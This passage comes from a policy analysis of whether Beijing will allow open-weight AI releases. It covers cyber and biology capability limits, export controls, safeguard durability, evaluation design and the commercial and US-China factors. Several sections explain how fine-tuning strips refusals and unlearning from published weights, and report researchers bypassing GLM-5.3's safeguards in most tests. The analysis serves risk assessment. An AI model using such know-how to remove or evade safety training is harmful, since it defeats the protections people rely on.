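No published test result marks the level of danger at which Beijing would block a release. A Chinese model that completed The Last Ones seven times out of ten would be a big step up from K3, but the simulated network in that test has no defenders. It would be more worrying if a model, after testers had retrained it as an attacker would, could reliably and cheaply break into realistic, defended copies of Chinese systems. If defenders also couldn't fix the weaknesses within a few months, officials would face a risk that they couldn't easily mitigate. The biological equivalent would be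 a trial in which novices with the model did far better at difficult laboratory work than novices with only a search engine.

A real attack might persuade leaders faster than any test. The clearest case would be if a group seriously damaged a Chinese hospital system, bank or power grid and plainly couldn't have done so without a downloaded Chinese model. Investigators might struggle to prove that the group needed a Chinese model, since tools like ARTEX let attackers swap one model for another.

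Outsiders could be sure that a model had reached the limit only if officials blocked its release and gave danger as the reason. MOFCOM could do this by refusing a licence for a general-purpose model under the export catalogue entry that bans AI that writes attack code. The final catalogue might also show the limit, if it gives numbers for the "performance thresholds" in that entry and applies them to general-purpose models.

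Other signs are easy to misread. Ding and Anderson mention Qwen4-Max's closed weights alongside the curbs on hacking ability, but Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep that model private. Moonshot's decision to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking and then publish it suggests the limit has not been reached, because on Webster's account a risk a developer can reduce isn't grounds for a ban.

Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research group TeamT5, gave Ding and Anderson a different account of Beijing's motives. He said Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset that calls for tighter export controls. If so, officials might hold a model back because it is valuable, even if they thought the danger was manageable. If MOFCOM blocked a model whose developer had already removed most of its hacking ability, Webster's forecast would look wrong and Li's explanation more likely.

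## Whether safeguards can hold after weights are published

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing it, which makes the model safer only if other people can't easily undo the change. Beijing could permit models that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish if developers can make such changes last. When the changes are easy to undo, officials have to judge a model by the most dangerous version someone could make from it. So far, the evidence on whether such changes last is moderately encouraging for biology and much weaker for hacking.

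### Why a refusal is easier to undo than ignorance

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the explanation. Developers usually teach refusals late in training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares this late training to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training can remove the wrapper, and the ability comes back quickly because the model doesn't have to relearn it. If the model never learned the material, someone has to teach it from scratch, which takes the right data and more computing power.

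Developers can protect hosted models by controlling who uses them, as well as through safeguards in the weights. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic can restrict one version and offer the other more widely because it controls the servers. If the weights of the safeguarded version were published, anyone who had them could try to remove the safeguards.

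Z.ai promised three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: a system to screen risky requests, a system to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems protect a service only if its host chooses to run them. The training to reject malicious tasks is built into the weights, but anyone who downloads them can remove it with further training. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. It can enforce that limit on its own service, but if the published weights include the same abilities, everyone who downloads them has those abilities too.

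Z.ai also cannot monitor or correct a downloaded copy, because the copy never has to contact the company. The security experts cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* make the same point about Tencent's model.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using what they call simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits if customers distrust open models, so an independent result would be stronger evidence. The comparison is also unequal if Claude's safeguards included filters on Anthropic's servers. But a government deciding whether to permit an open release would face the same inequality, because a developer can't filter copies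 of its model that run on other people's servers.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of the training data

The most promising method is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested it by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but were otherwise normal.

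Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology, and clears any document that contains fewer than two of those terms. In the second, a small language model the team trained on labelled examples classifies the remaining documents by whether they are really about the dangerous topics. The whole process takes less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, because the word search needs little computation and clears more than 90% of the documents. For the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged, about one document in twelve.

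The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about sensitive biology in the format where answers were hardest to guess. Their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update to the weights). The models remained substantially resistant. Safeguards that other researchers had added after a model's main training typically failed within a few hundred steps.

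This is a large improvement, but the test was small. The added text was about 1/1,800 the size of the original training data, which had 550 billion tokens, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can manage a hundred steps can almost certainly manage thousands more. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle. Their documents came from a collection that had cost its creators more than 200,000 dollars, and material on real weapons would be harder to obtain, which would stop an amateur sooner than a government laboratory.

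The main remaining weakness is that a filtered model can still use information someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues showed the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones did well because they could still read and reason. The researchers argue that a person who can find the passage may not need much help from the model. This is less reassuring for stronger models, since a capable model with a search tool might combine thousands of papers in ways a novice couldn't.

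It is also unclear whether the result holds for frontier models. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, each of these models took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the largest Chinese training runs. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version correctly answered half the questions in a standard test of sensitive biology. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and tests on models this small can't rule that out.

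### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is a set of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works much less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn almost anywhere.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. It takes some specialised facts, but much of it is reading code closely, noticing where a program does something its author didn't intend, and trying inputs until the program breaks. Programmers do much the same when they debug their own work, so a developer who removed everything that builds this skill would end up with a much worse coding model.

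GLM-5.3 became better at hacking through general training. Z.ai started with the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it on longer and more varied tasks. Its ExploitBench score for building working attacks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. These gains came faster than Z.ai expected, the company says. If general training did cause them, a filter that catches only documents about hacking would miss much of what makes a model good at it.

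The ability to find flaws may still be partly separable from the ability to exploit them, since a model can be excellent at the first and only moderately good at the second. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%, but it was far behind on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of filtering. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as an American official alleges. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about attacks. That would explain why K3 did well on general tests but much worse on hacking. But the allegation is unproven, and Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking skill.

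### What Moonshot and Tencent left out

Moonshot found hacking material in two later stages of K3.1 Pro's training and removed it while keeping general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One stage was mid-training, when a developer trains an already trained model on more selected text. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

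Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version is more useful than most company claims because it isolates the effect of filtering. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version scored 90.5%. If these scores are shares of tasks completed, filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

The unfiltered version's odds of success are about 2.2 times the filtered version's, or roughly 150 points on CAISI's scale. That is about a third of the gap that CAISI equated with eight months of progress. If the two tests were comparable, which nobody has shown, Moonshot's filtering would have set K3.1 Pro back by two or three months.

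But K3.1 Pro doesn't lack knowledge of hacking the way O'Brien and colleagues' models lack knowledge of dangerous biology. Moonshot built it by training K3 further, so it probably retains most of what K3 had learned. The filtering limited how much more it learned, but The Indian Express reports that it still beat its predecessor on Moonshot's test.

Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak promise while closed American models are ahead, because Moonshot could publish a model almost as good as theirs at hacking without extending the frontier.

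Tencent tried to separate defence from attack. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained Hy4 to find and help fix flaws, and excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Defence and attack overlap, though, because defenders also test their own systems for weaknesses, and an attacker can use a model that is good at finding flaws.

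Tencent's own audit of Hy4's hacking ability was reassuring, but Sunil and Baptista give no scores for it. A comparison of Hy4 with an unfiltered version, like the one Moonshot reported for K3.1 Pro, would help.

An earlier version of Hy4 may be less restricted. Tencent published a preview version in August, and its model card, *Hy4 Preview*, lists security experts among the staff who helped build training data. If that data included attack techniques, anyone who kept the preview has a version of Hy4 trained on them.

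Tencent also concluded that Hy4 couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*, the model has substantial knowledge of biology but is worse than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments. If so, its safety depends on lacking a skill that later training might supply.

The removals that Moonshot and Tencent describe in detail are of hacking material, but the best experimental evidence for filtering comes from biology. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". That seems fair, as long as nobody assumes a filtered coding model can't hack.

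### Removing knowledge after training

A company that has already trained an unfiltered model can try to remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested a leading method, circuit breaking. It trains the model to change its internal activity on a forbidden subject enough to disrupt its processing of that subject, while keeping its response to harmless text the same.

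Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when the team only asked the model questions without altering it. But it wore off rapidly under further training, even on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology. A factory that retrained a model on its own manuals could therefore undo circuit breaking accidentally, then pass the model on.

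Circuit breaking helps with the main weakness of filtering. Models with both protections mostly failed to use dangerous biology information even when the prompt contained the answer. None of the defences held when researchers both trained the models further and supplied the information.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also simulate attacks during training. They disturb the model's internal activity in ways that bring out harmful behaviour and train it to behave safely anyway, hoping that this will carry over to real tampering. O'Brien and colleagues added a method of this kind to circuit breaking. The combination resisted some adversarial prompts better than circuit breaking alone, but overall it performed much the same.

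They decided not to test another method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier researchers had found that it held up poorly under further training and made the model's writing less fluent.

Safeguards are hard to maintain after release partly because a developer can test them beforehand only against the attacks it thinks of. People with the weights can try any attack for years, including techniques invented after the model was trained.

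The team also tried teaching their models false biology, so that any dangerous answers would be wrong. This didn't work either. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

### Publishing a weaker version

A company can publish a model too weak to be dangerous and keep its stronger one on its own servers. Alibaba's plan to release smaller Qwen4 models openly and keep the flagship closed has this effect, whatever the company's reasons. This method doesn't depend on suppressing an ability that remains in the weights, and publishing the weaker model adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public.

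How well it works depends on how far others can improve the published model. Z.ai more than doubled GLM's ExploitBench score between June and August without changing the base model. Someone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 would have started from a similar point but lacked Z.ai's staff, chips and practice tasks. An amateur almost certainly couldn't have repeated the improvement, but a rival company or a government agency perhaps could have.

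A weaker version therefore protects better against criminals with little money than against states. That may suit Beijing reasonably well if Webster is right that officials already assume powerful governments can attack China by other means.

### Delaying release while defenders patch

Delaying a release gives defenders time but doesn't make the weights less dangerous. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview also gave defenders time, though the company had no plan to publish the weights. The organisations with access used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had about four months before GLM-5.3's weights were published. Fasano and colleagues regard GLM-5.3 as the kind of model this head start was meant to prepare defenders for.

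Z.ai's delay was much shorter. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised the weights in about two weeks, after further safety checks. In tests with Chinese security teams, its systems had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of these were medium or high severity and some of the flaws were about 40 years old.

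Only 53 of the findings were public at the announcement, according to My Big Plunge. Z.ai was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. The warnings were worth giving, but two weeks was far too short to fix the other 2,383 flaws. The projects would have had to repair about 170 a day, and users would then have had to install the repairs. Secrecy also protects less once the weights are public, because another copy of GLM-5.3 can probably find the same flaws.

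How much a delay helps also depends on who can use the model in the meantime. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reposted Wired article, describes a limited release to trusted partners, while My Big Plunge says the model was available through Z.ai's coding products and API. If ordinary customers had access, attackers could also have used the model during the delay, although Z.ai could have screened their requests.

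Beyond the warnings, Z.ai offered defenders some help by launching OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and promising to audit selected open-source projects. The Standard reports that the company wanted smaller security teams to have tools like those Anthropic reserves for vetted users. These teams can keep using the model after its release, so their defensive work needn't stop when the delay ends.

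For biology a short delay does almost nothing, since no company would wait as long as a vaccine takes.

### What a convincing test would contain

To find out before publication whether a safeguard will hold, independent evaluators would have to test at least four altered versions or setups:

- a copy that they have trained to recover the dangerous skill;
- a copy that they have trained on harmless business data;
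- the original model with relevant documents or a search tool;
- a retrained copy with the same documents or tool.

The second would have exposed the weakness of circuit breaking, and the fourth defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

Evaluators should state their budget in advance, including computing power, training examples, money and expert time. The budget should exceed what the attackers in question could plausibly use. *Deep Ignorance* is a good example of how to report one, giving the number of steps and tokens, the chips and the hours. But its budget would be too small to test a frontier model that a well-funded group might want to alter.

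They should also fix the pass mark before testing. Suppose an altered copy must succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts at a realistic attack. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If a model's true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes falls below 5% only after about 300 attempts. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that the model can't succeed. When UK AISI and CAISI saw Kimi K3 complete their simulated network attack once in ten runs, the result was compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. More runs can be inexpensive. UK AISI estimated that one run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, so 300 would cost about $360.

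Even a precise score on a biology test is useless if the test measures something other than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard test, so they removed questions that a model could guess from the answer choices alone.

Test conditions also affect results. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, reported different results for two setups of the model. One used Moonshot's hosted service, with step-by-step reasoning and a filter switched on. The other ran the published weights on another company's servers with both off. Because the host, the reasoning and the filter all changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them affected the results. Evaluators should change one condition at a time and judge the model by its worst result.

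Even if a model passes the safeguard tests well, an attack that testers didn't try might still succeed. The margin between the worst test result and the pass mark should therefore be wider for harms that defenders can't repair.

The current gap between a model's launch and the publication of its weights is long enough for a first check, as UK AISI and CAISI showed with K3. But CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments of GLM-5.3 on 17 and 29 September respectively, weeks after its weights became public. Tests that need biology specialists would take longer than a few days.

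Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the risk-reduction measures, which makes a very informative experiment possible. Evaluators could train the published version further and record how much effort it takes to raise its score from 81.0% to 90.5%. If a few hundred training steps were enough, the filtering achieved little. If the gap remained after training on a budget that few attackers could match, officials would have good evidence that a developer can publish a strong coding model and still withhold some of its hacking skill.

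## Whether companies would still publish and what Washington's choices change

Even if Beijing permits open releases, companies will decide whether to make them, and they have chips and staff to pay for. Publishing a flagship model tends to suit a startup better than a cloud company. American policy affects how much either can earn from publishing and how Beijing weighs openness against control.

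### Startups and cloud companies

Moonshot initially kept its model closed. According to the blog Interconnected, the first Kimi model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later generations. American programmers found those models good and cheap, and by July 2026 K3 was on the front page of the New York Times.

Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that Moonshot can keep selling its API and subscriptions after other companies start hosting K3. He expects wide use to give a young company influence it couldn't win with its own limited hardware.

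A cloud company has more to lose from publishing weights, because it has more infrastructure to serve users itself and can sell them other services. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen3.6 closed. If Alibaba publishes a model's weights, a customer can rent the model from Amazon without opening an Alibaba account.

Alibaba gains from openness, mostly through smaller models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products (Jordamøn 2026, *The open-source runway*). A small model can attract those developers about as well as a flagship, so a cloud company has good reason to publish its small models and rent out its largest.

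Moonshot's incentives could change too. It raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and is preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources cited in Business Standard's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Public shareholders may care more about revenue than about fame among programmers. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's backers, can profit from K3's success while keeping its own best model closed.

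### Alibaba's changes of course

Jordamøn dates Alibaba's retreat from open weights to September 2025, when the company launched Qwen3-Max as a closed model. Earlier Max models were also closed, so the bigger change was in Alibaba's other models. Around the start of April 2026, it released three closed models within three days, including an image generator and Qwen3.6-Plus. It published the weights of its WAN video models up to version 2.2 but kept versions 2.5 to 2.7 closed. Qwen3.7-Max was closed, "like other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025", according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

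Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. Alibaba promised its weights on 19 July (The Indian Express, *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3*, 2026) and published them in August. In November, the closed Qwen4-Max Preview required a monthly plan costing 39 to 312 yuan. OhmyNews compares the plans to mobile phone contracts because unused credits expire each month and the plans tie customers to Alibaba's coding and office tools. The subscription requirement ended with the preview, and TecAdmin reports that customers can pay for the final Qwen4-Max by the token.

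Commercial motives best explain the closed releases. Alibaba wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, which Jordamøn estimates would require growth of more than 40% a year. It has pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure. Alibaba began closing its top models more than a year before MOFCOM published its draft export controls.

Alibaba's August release of Qwen3.8-Max is harder to explain, because official pressure and the company's cloud business should both have kept the model closed. MOFCOM had already met Alibaba about limiting foreign access to its best models. The Strategist attributes the release to Xi's speech in favour of openness. But Moonshot had unveiled K3 the day before the speech, so Alibaba may equally have feared that K3 would become the standard open flagship.

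Official pressure is possible in the case of Qwen4-Max. Its 2.4 trillion parameters put it over the draft's size limit, and a company of Alibaba's size might prefer to wait for the final rules. The price is mild evidence of a commercial motive. Qwen3.8-Max cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50, a quarter less, and uses about a quarter fewer active parameters. Alibaba seems to have passed the saving on to customers, as a company trying to win cloud business would.

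Alibaba's next steps may clarify why it has kept Qwen4-Max's weights private. If it was waiting for the rules, it could publish them soon after MOFCOM finalises the catalogue and shows that the automatic licence works. If its reasons were commercial, it would more likely keep them private until it had a successor to sell or an open rival took its customers.

### Charging companies that host the model

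Moonshot AI and Alibaba have both looked for a way to publish weights and still earn money when other companies host the models. The 20-million-dollar revenue threshold in Moonshot's licence for K3 applies to "model as a service" businesses, which give customers direct access to a model through an API or let them train it further. The threshold counts all the revenue of the business and its affiliates, so a large cloud company needs a separate agreement before it sells any access to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

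Many other users do not have to pay Moonshot. Any company can use K3 internally without an agreement. The definition also excludes businesses that only pass requests to another host and products with the model built into a specific feature. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3", unless it gets the model through Moonshot or a certified partner.

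The licence sets no price. Reuters' sources say Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. Talks were at an early stage in late August, and the companies still had to settle the revenue split, access to data and how to audit token use. Auditing is difficult because Moonshot can't see what happens on a host's servers. Moonshot has signed similar deals with some smaller platforms, and the Chinese firm Chinasoft International announced one in July.

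Alibaba's terms for Qwen3.8-Max are similar but have a higher threshold. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* cites reports that a host with more than 50 million dollars in revenue over twelve months needs a separate licence, and that the same applies to companies offering an "AI work assistant". The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has no such condition.

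Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* that revenue sharing in these deals turns cloud companies from buyers into long-term partners. In the same article, the economist Liu Gang goes further and treats the Americans' willingness to negotiate as proof of K3's "irreplaceable value". That is too strong, since companies often explore deals they never sign.

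### What publishing is worth

An example with invented figures shows why the same licence can suit a startup but not a cloud company. Suppose each has a closed model for which customers would pay 100 million dollars a year, and serving them costs half that. The startup has only enough servers to meet 60 million dollars of this demand. The cloud company can meet all of it, and makes another 20 million dollars by selling the same customers other services.

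If either company publishes the weights, competition from other hosts forces it to cut its price by 10%. The startup's servers stay full, because customers it used to turn away replace those who leave. The cloud company loses 40% of its customers. Other hosts sell 100 million dollars' worth of access to the model and pay the developer 30% of it. In millions of dollars a year, after the cost of serving customers, the results are:

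| | Startup, closed | Startup, open | Cloud company, closed | Cloud company, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model service | 30 | 24 | 50 | 24 |
| Other cloud services | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Share of other hosts' revenue | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 54 | 70 | 66 |

The startup earns $24 million more by publishing, and the cloud company earns $4 million less. The startup gains from publishing at any share above 6%. The cloud company would need a share above 34%, which is more than Moonshot is asking for.

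If the licence let other hosts use the model for free, the startup would give up 6 million dollars a year and the cloud company 34 million. The startup might think the fame, recruits and feedback it gained in return were worth it.

The result depends heavily on how much other hosts sell, and Washington can change that. If American hosts account for $80 million of the $100 million in sales and a US ban stops those sales, the startup's share falls from $30 million to $6 million. Its total falls to $30 million, the same as if it had kept the model closed and still filled its servers with customers elsewhere. It would then have no direct financial reason to publish.

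### Bans, labels and American competition

Moonshot's licence makes a US ban easier to enforce against hosts. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. But a host that signs a contract with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it. The Commerce Department could try to block that under its ICTS rule, which covers technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries. The government could also sanction Moonshot.

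The threat is real, but Washington had sent mixed signals by late 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and Washington was discussing a ban on open models based on their country of origin. The three cloud giants were still negotiating with Moonshot a month later, so they evidently thought a deal might be possible. In November, Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead, which he considered the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

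A US ban would probably push Chinese companies towards closed models but make a formal Chinese ban less likely. Developers would lose revenue, while American rivals and spies could still get copies, so the security risk to Beijing would stay about the same. But Beijing could present open weights as an offer to countries that Washington wants to exclude, as state media were already doing in July. A Chinese ban at that moment would weaken the contrast with Washington.

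Requiring American products to disclose a Chinese model's origin would matter much less. K3's licence already requires the largest products to display its name, and customers who mind using a Chinese model can easily find out where it comes from. A label might put off hospitals or government contractors, but Moonshot's contracts would still be legal, so Beijing would have little reason to change its policy.

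American government testing could make it easier for China to permit releases. The US and UK tests of K3 gave Chinese officials free evidence about the model before its weights came out. Those officials would be less likely to trust such results if Washington used them to justify keeping Chinese competitors out of the American market.

Stronger American open models would probably help keep Chinese releases permitted, because China would then protect little by withholding a model and would lose users. Chan thinks American laboratories would be making a mistake to give up on open weights. OpenAI and Google offer some open models, and the startup Thinking Machines released its first, Inkling, in July, but the leading companies keep their best models closed. Government funding could narrow that gap. If it doesn't narrow, China will have most of the strongest open models, and its officials may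 be more tempted to use access to them as leverage.

### Chips abroad

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

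The rule gives Chinese startups another reason to publish weights, because it will be harder for them to rent chips abroad to serve customers themselves. MOFCOM's draft would make things easier for Chinese companies that build their own computing centres abroad, but those centres are now harder to equip in the five listed countries. American cloud companies can still ship chips to their own data centres there and could run published Chinese models on them. So the rule could make Moonshot more dependent on the American companies it was negotiating with in August.

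Having fewer rented chips would also slow Chinese developers' training. Their models would then lag further behind, which would give Beijing less reason to restrict releases. But if developers can't train frontier models at all, permission to publish them matters less.

Looser chip controls would have the opposite effects. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. Startups with more chips could serve more of their own customers, and Chinese models might catch up sooner. But this may not happen quickly. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they can already buy under licence, as China tries to build up its own chip industry.

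MOFCOM threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule came out, and the export catalogue is an obvious tool for them. Delaying open releases would hurt American companies that build on Chinese models, but also Chinese developers and users everywhere else. Tencent published Hy4's weights three days after the threat, so Beijing evidently didn't stop all releases in retaliation. Hy4 is well below the draft's size limit, so its release is weaker evidence about the largest models.

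### Distillation

American officials accuse Moonshot of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally and of stealing from Anthropic's Fable to help build K3. The alleged theft was through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Both could have contributed, because a company can train a model with a new architecture on a rival's outputs.

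If Chinese developers depend on distillation, effective measures against it would slow them down and, as with chip controls, give Beijing less reason to restrict their models. By contrast, a sanction against a named company such as Moonshot could cause it to lose its American hosts. It would then have less reason to publish, even if Beijing still allowed it to.

The dispute might also make Chinese officials think harder about what their own companies give away, since K3's licence doesn't forbid training other models on its outputs. If a Chinese model took the lead, officials could use Washington's arguments to justify keeping the weights private.

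### The US–China dialogue

The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The American and Chinese statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents.

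Bessent gave a more concrete agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Three accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November mention no shared test, capability limit or rule on publishing weights. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which the other two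 accounts don't mention.

### Shared limits and incident notices

A shared safety threshold would probably make open releases easier at first and harder later. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that a model is safe to publish if it breaks into a defended test network in fewer than one attempt in 100. A Chinese official could then approve a model below the threshold with less fear of blame, and Washington would find it harder to call the release reckless. But as models improve, more of them would exceed the threshold, unless developers found safeguards that still work after the weights are published.

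Each side could check the other's open releases by downloading and testing them, which it can't do with closed models. This would make cheating easy to detect, though it wouldn't undo a bad release. Agreeing on the test would be harder, because a government that shares its best hacking tests also reveals what it knows how to attack.

Mutual restraint would be a worse bargain for China. Leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so a joint promise not to publish the most capable weights would barely affect them, while Chinese startups would lose one of their main ways to compete. Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as access to chips. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so he may not want such a bargain either.

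Incident notices are easier to agree on and could help more. If American companies encounter a new danger first, a prompt and detailed warning would give Chinese officials several months to get the same fault fixed in Chinese models before they are published. Officials would then either require a targeted fix or stop the most advanced releases, depending largely on whether the Americans could explain how to fix the problem as well as what had happened.

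The channel would work less well in the other direction, because Chinese developers may not know what downloaded copies of their models have done. Chinese officials might see the channel mainly as a place where Washington complains about their open models, which could make them more cautious about approving the next release.

Trade disputes could also slow the talks. He Weiwen, of the Chinese think tank Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that both sides must manage their differences over the November chip rule to keep relations from getting worse. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may also have to decide the future of the tariff truce.
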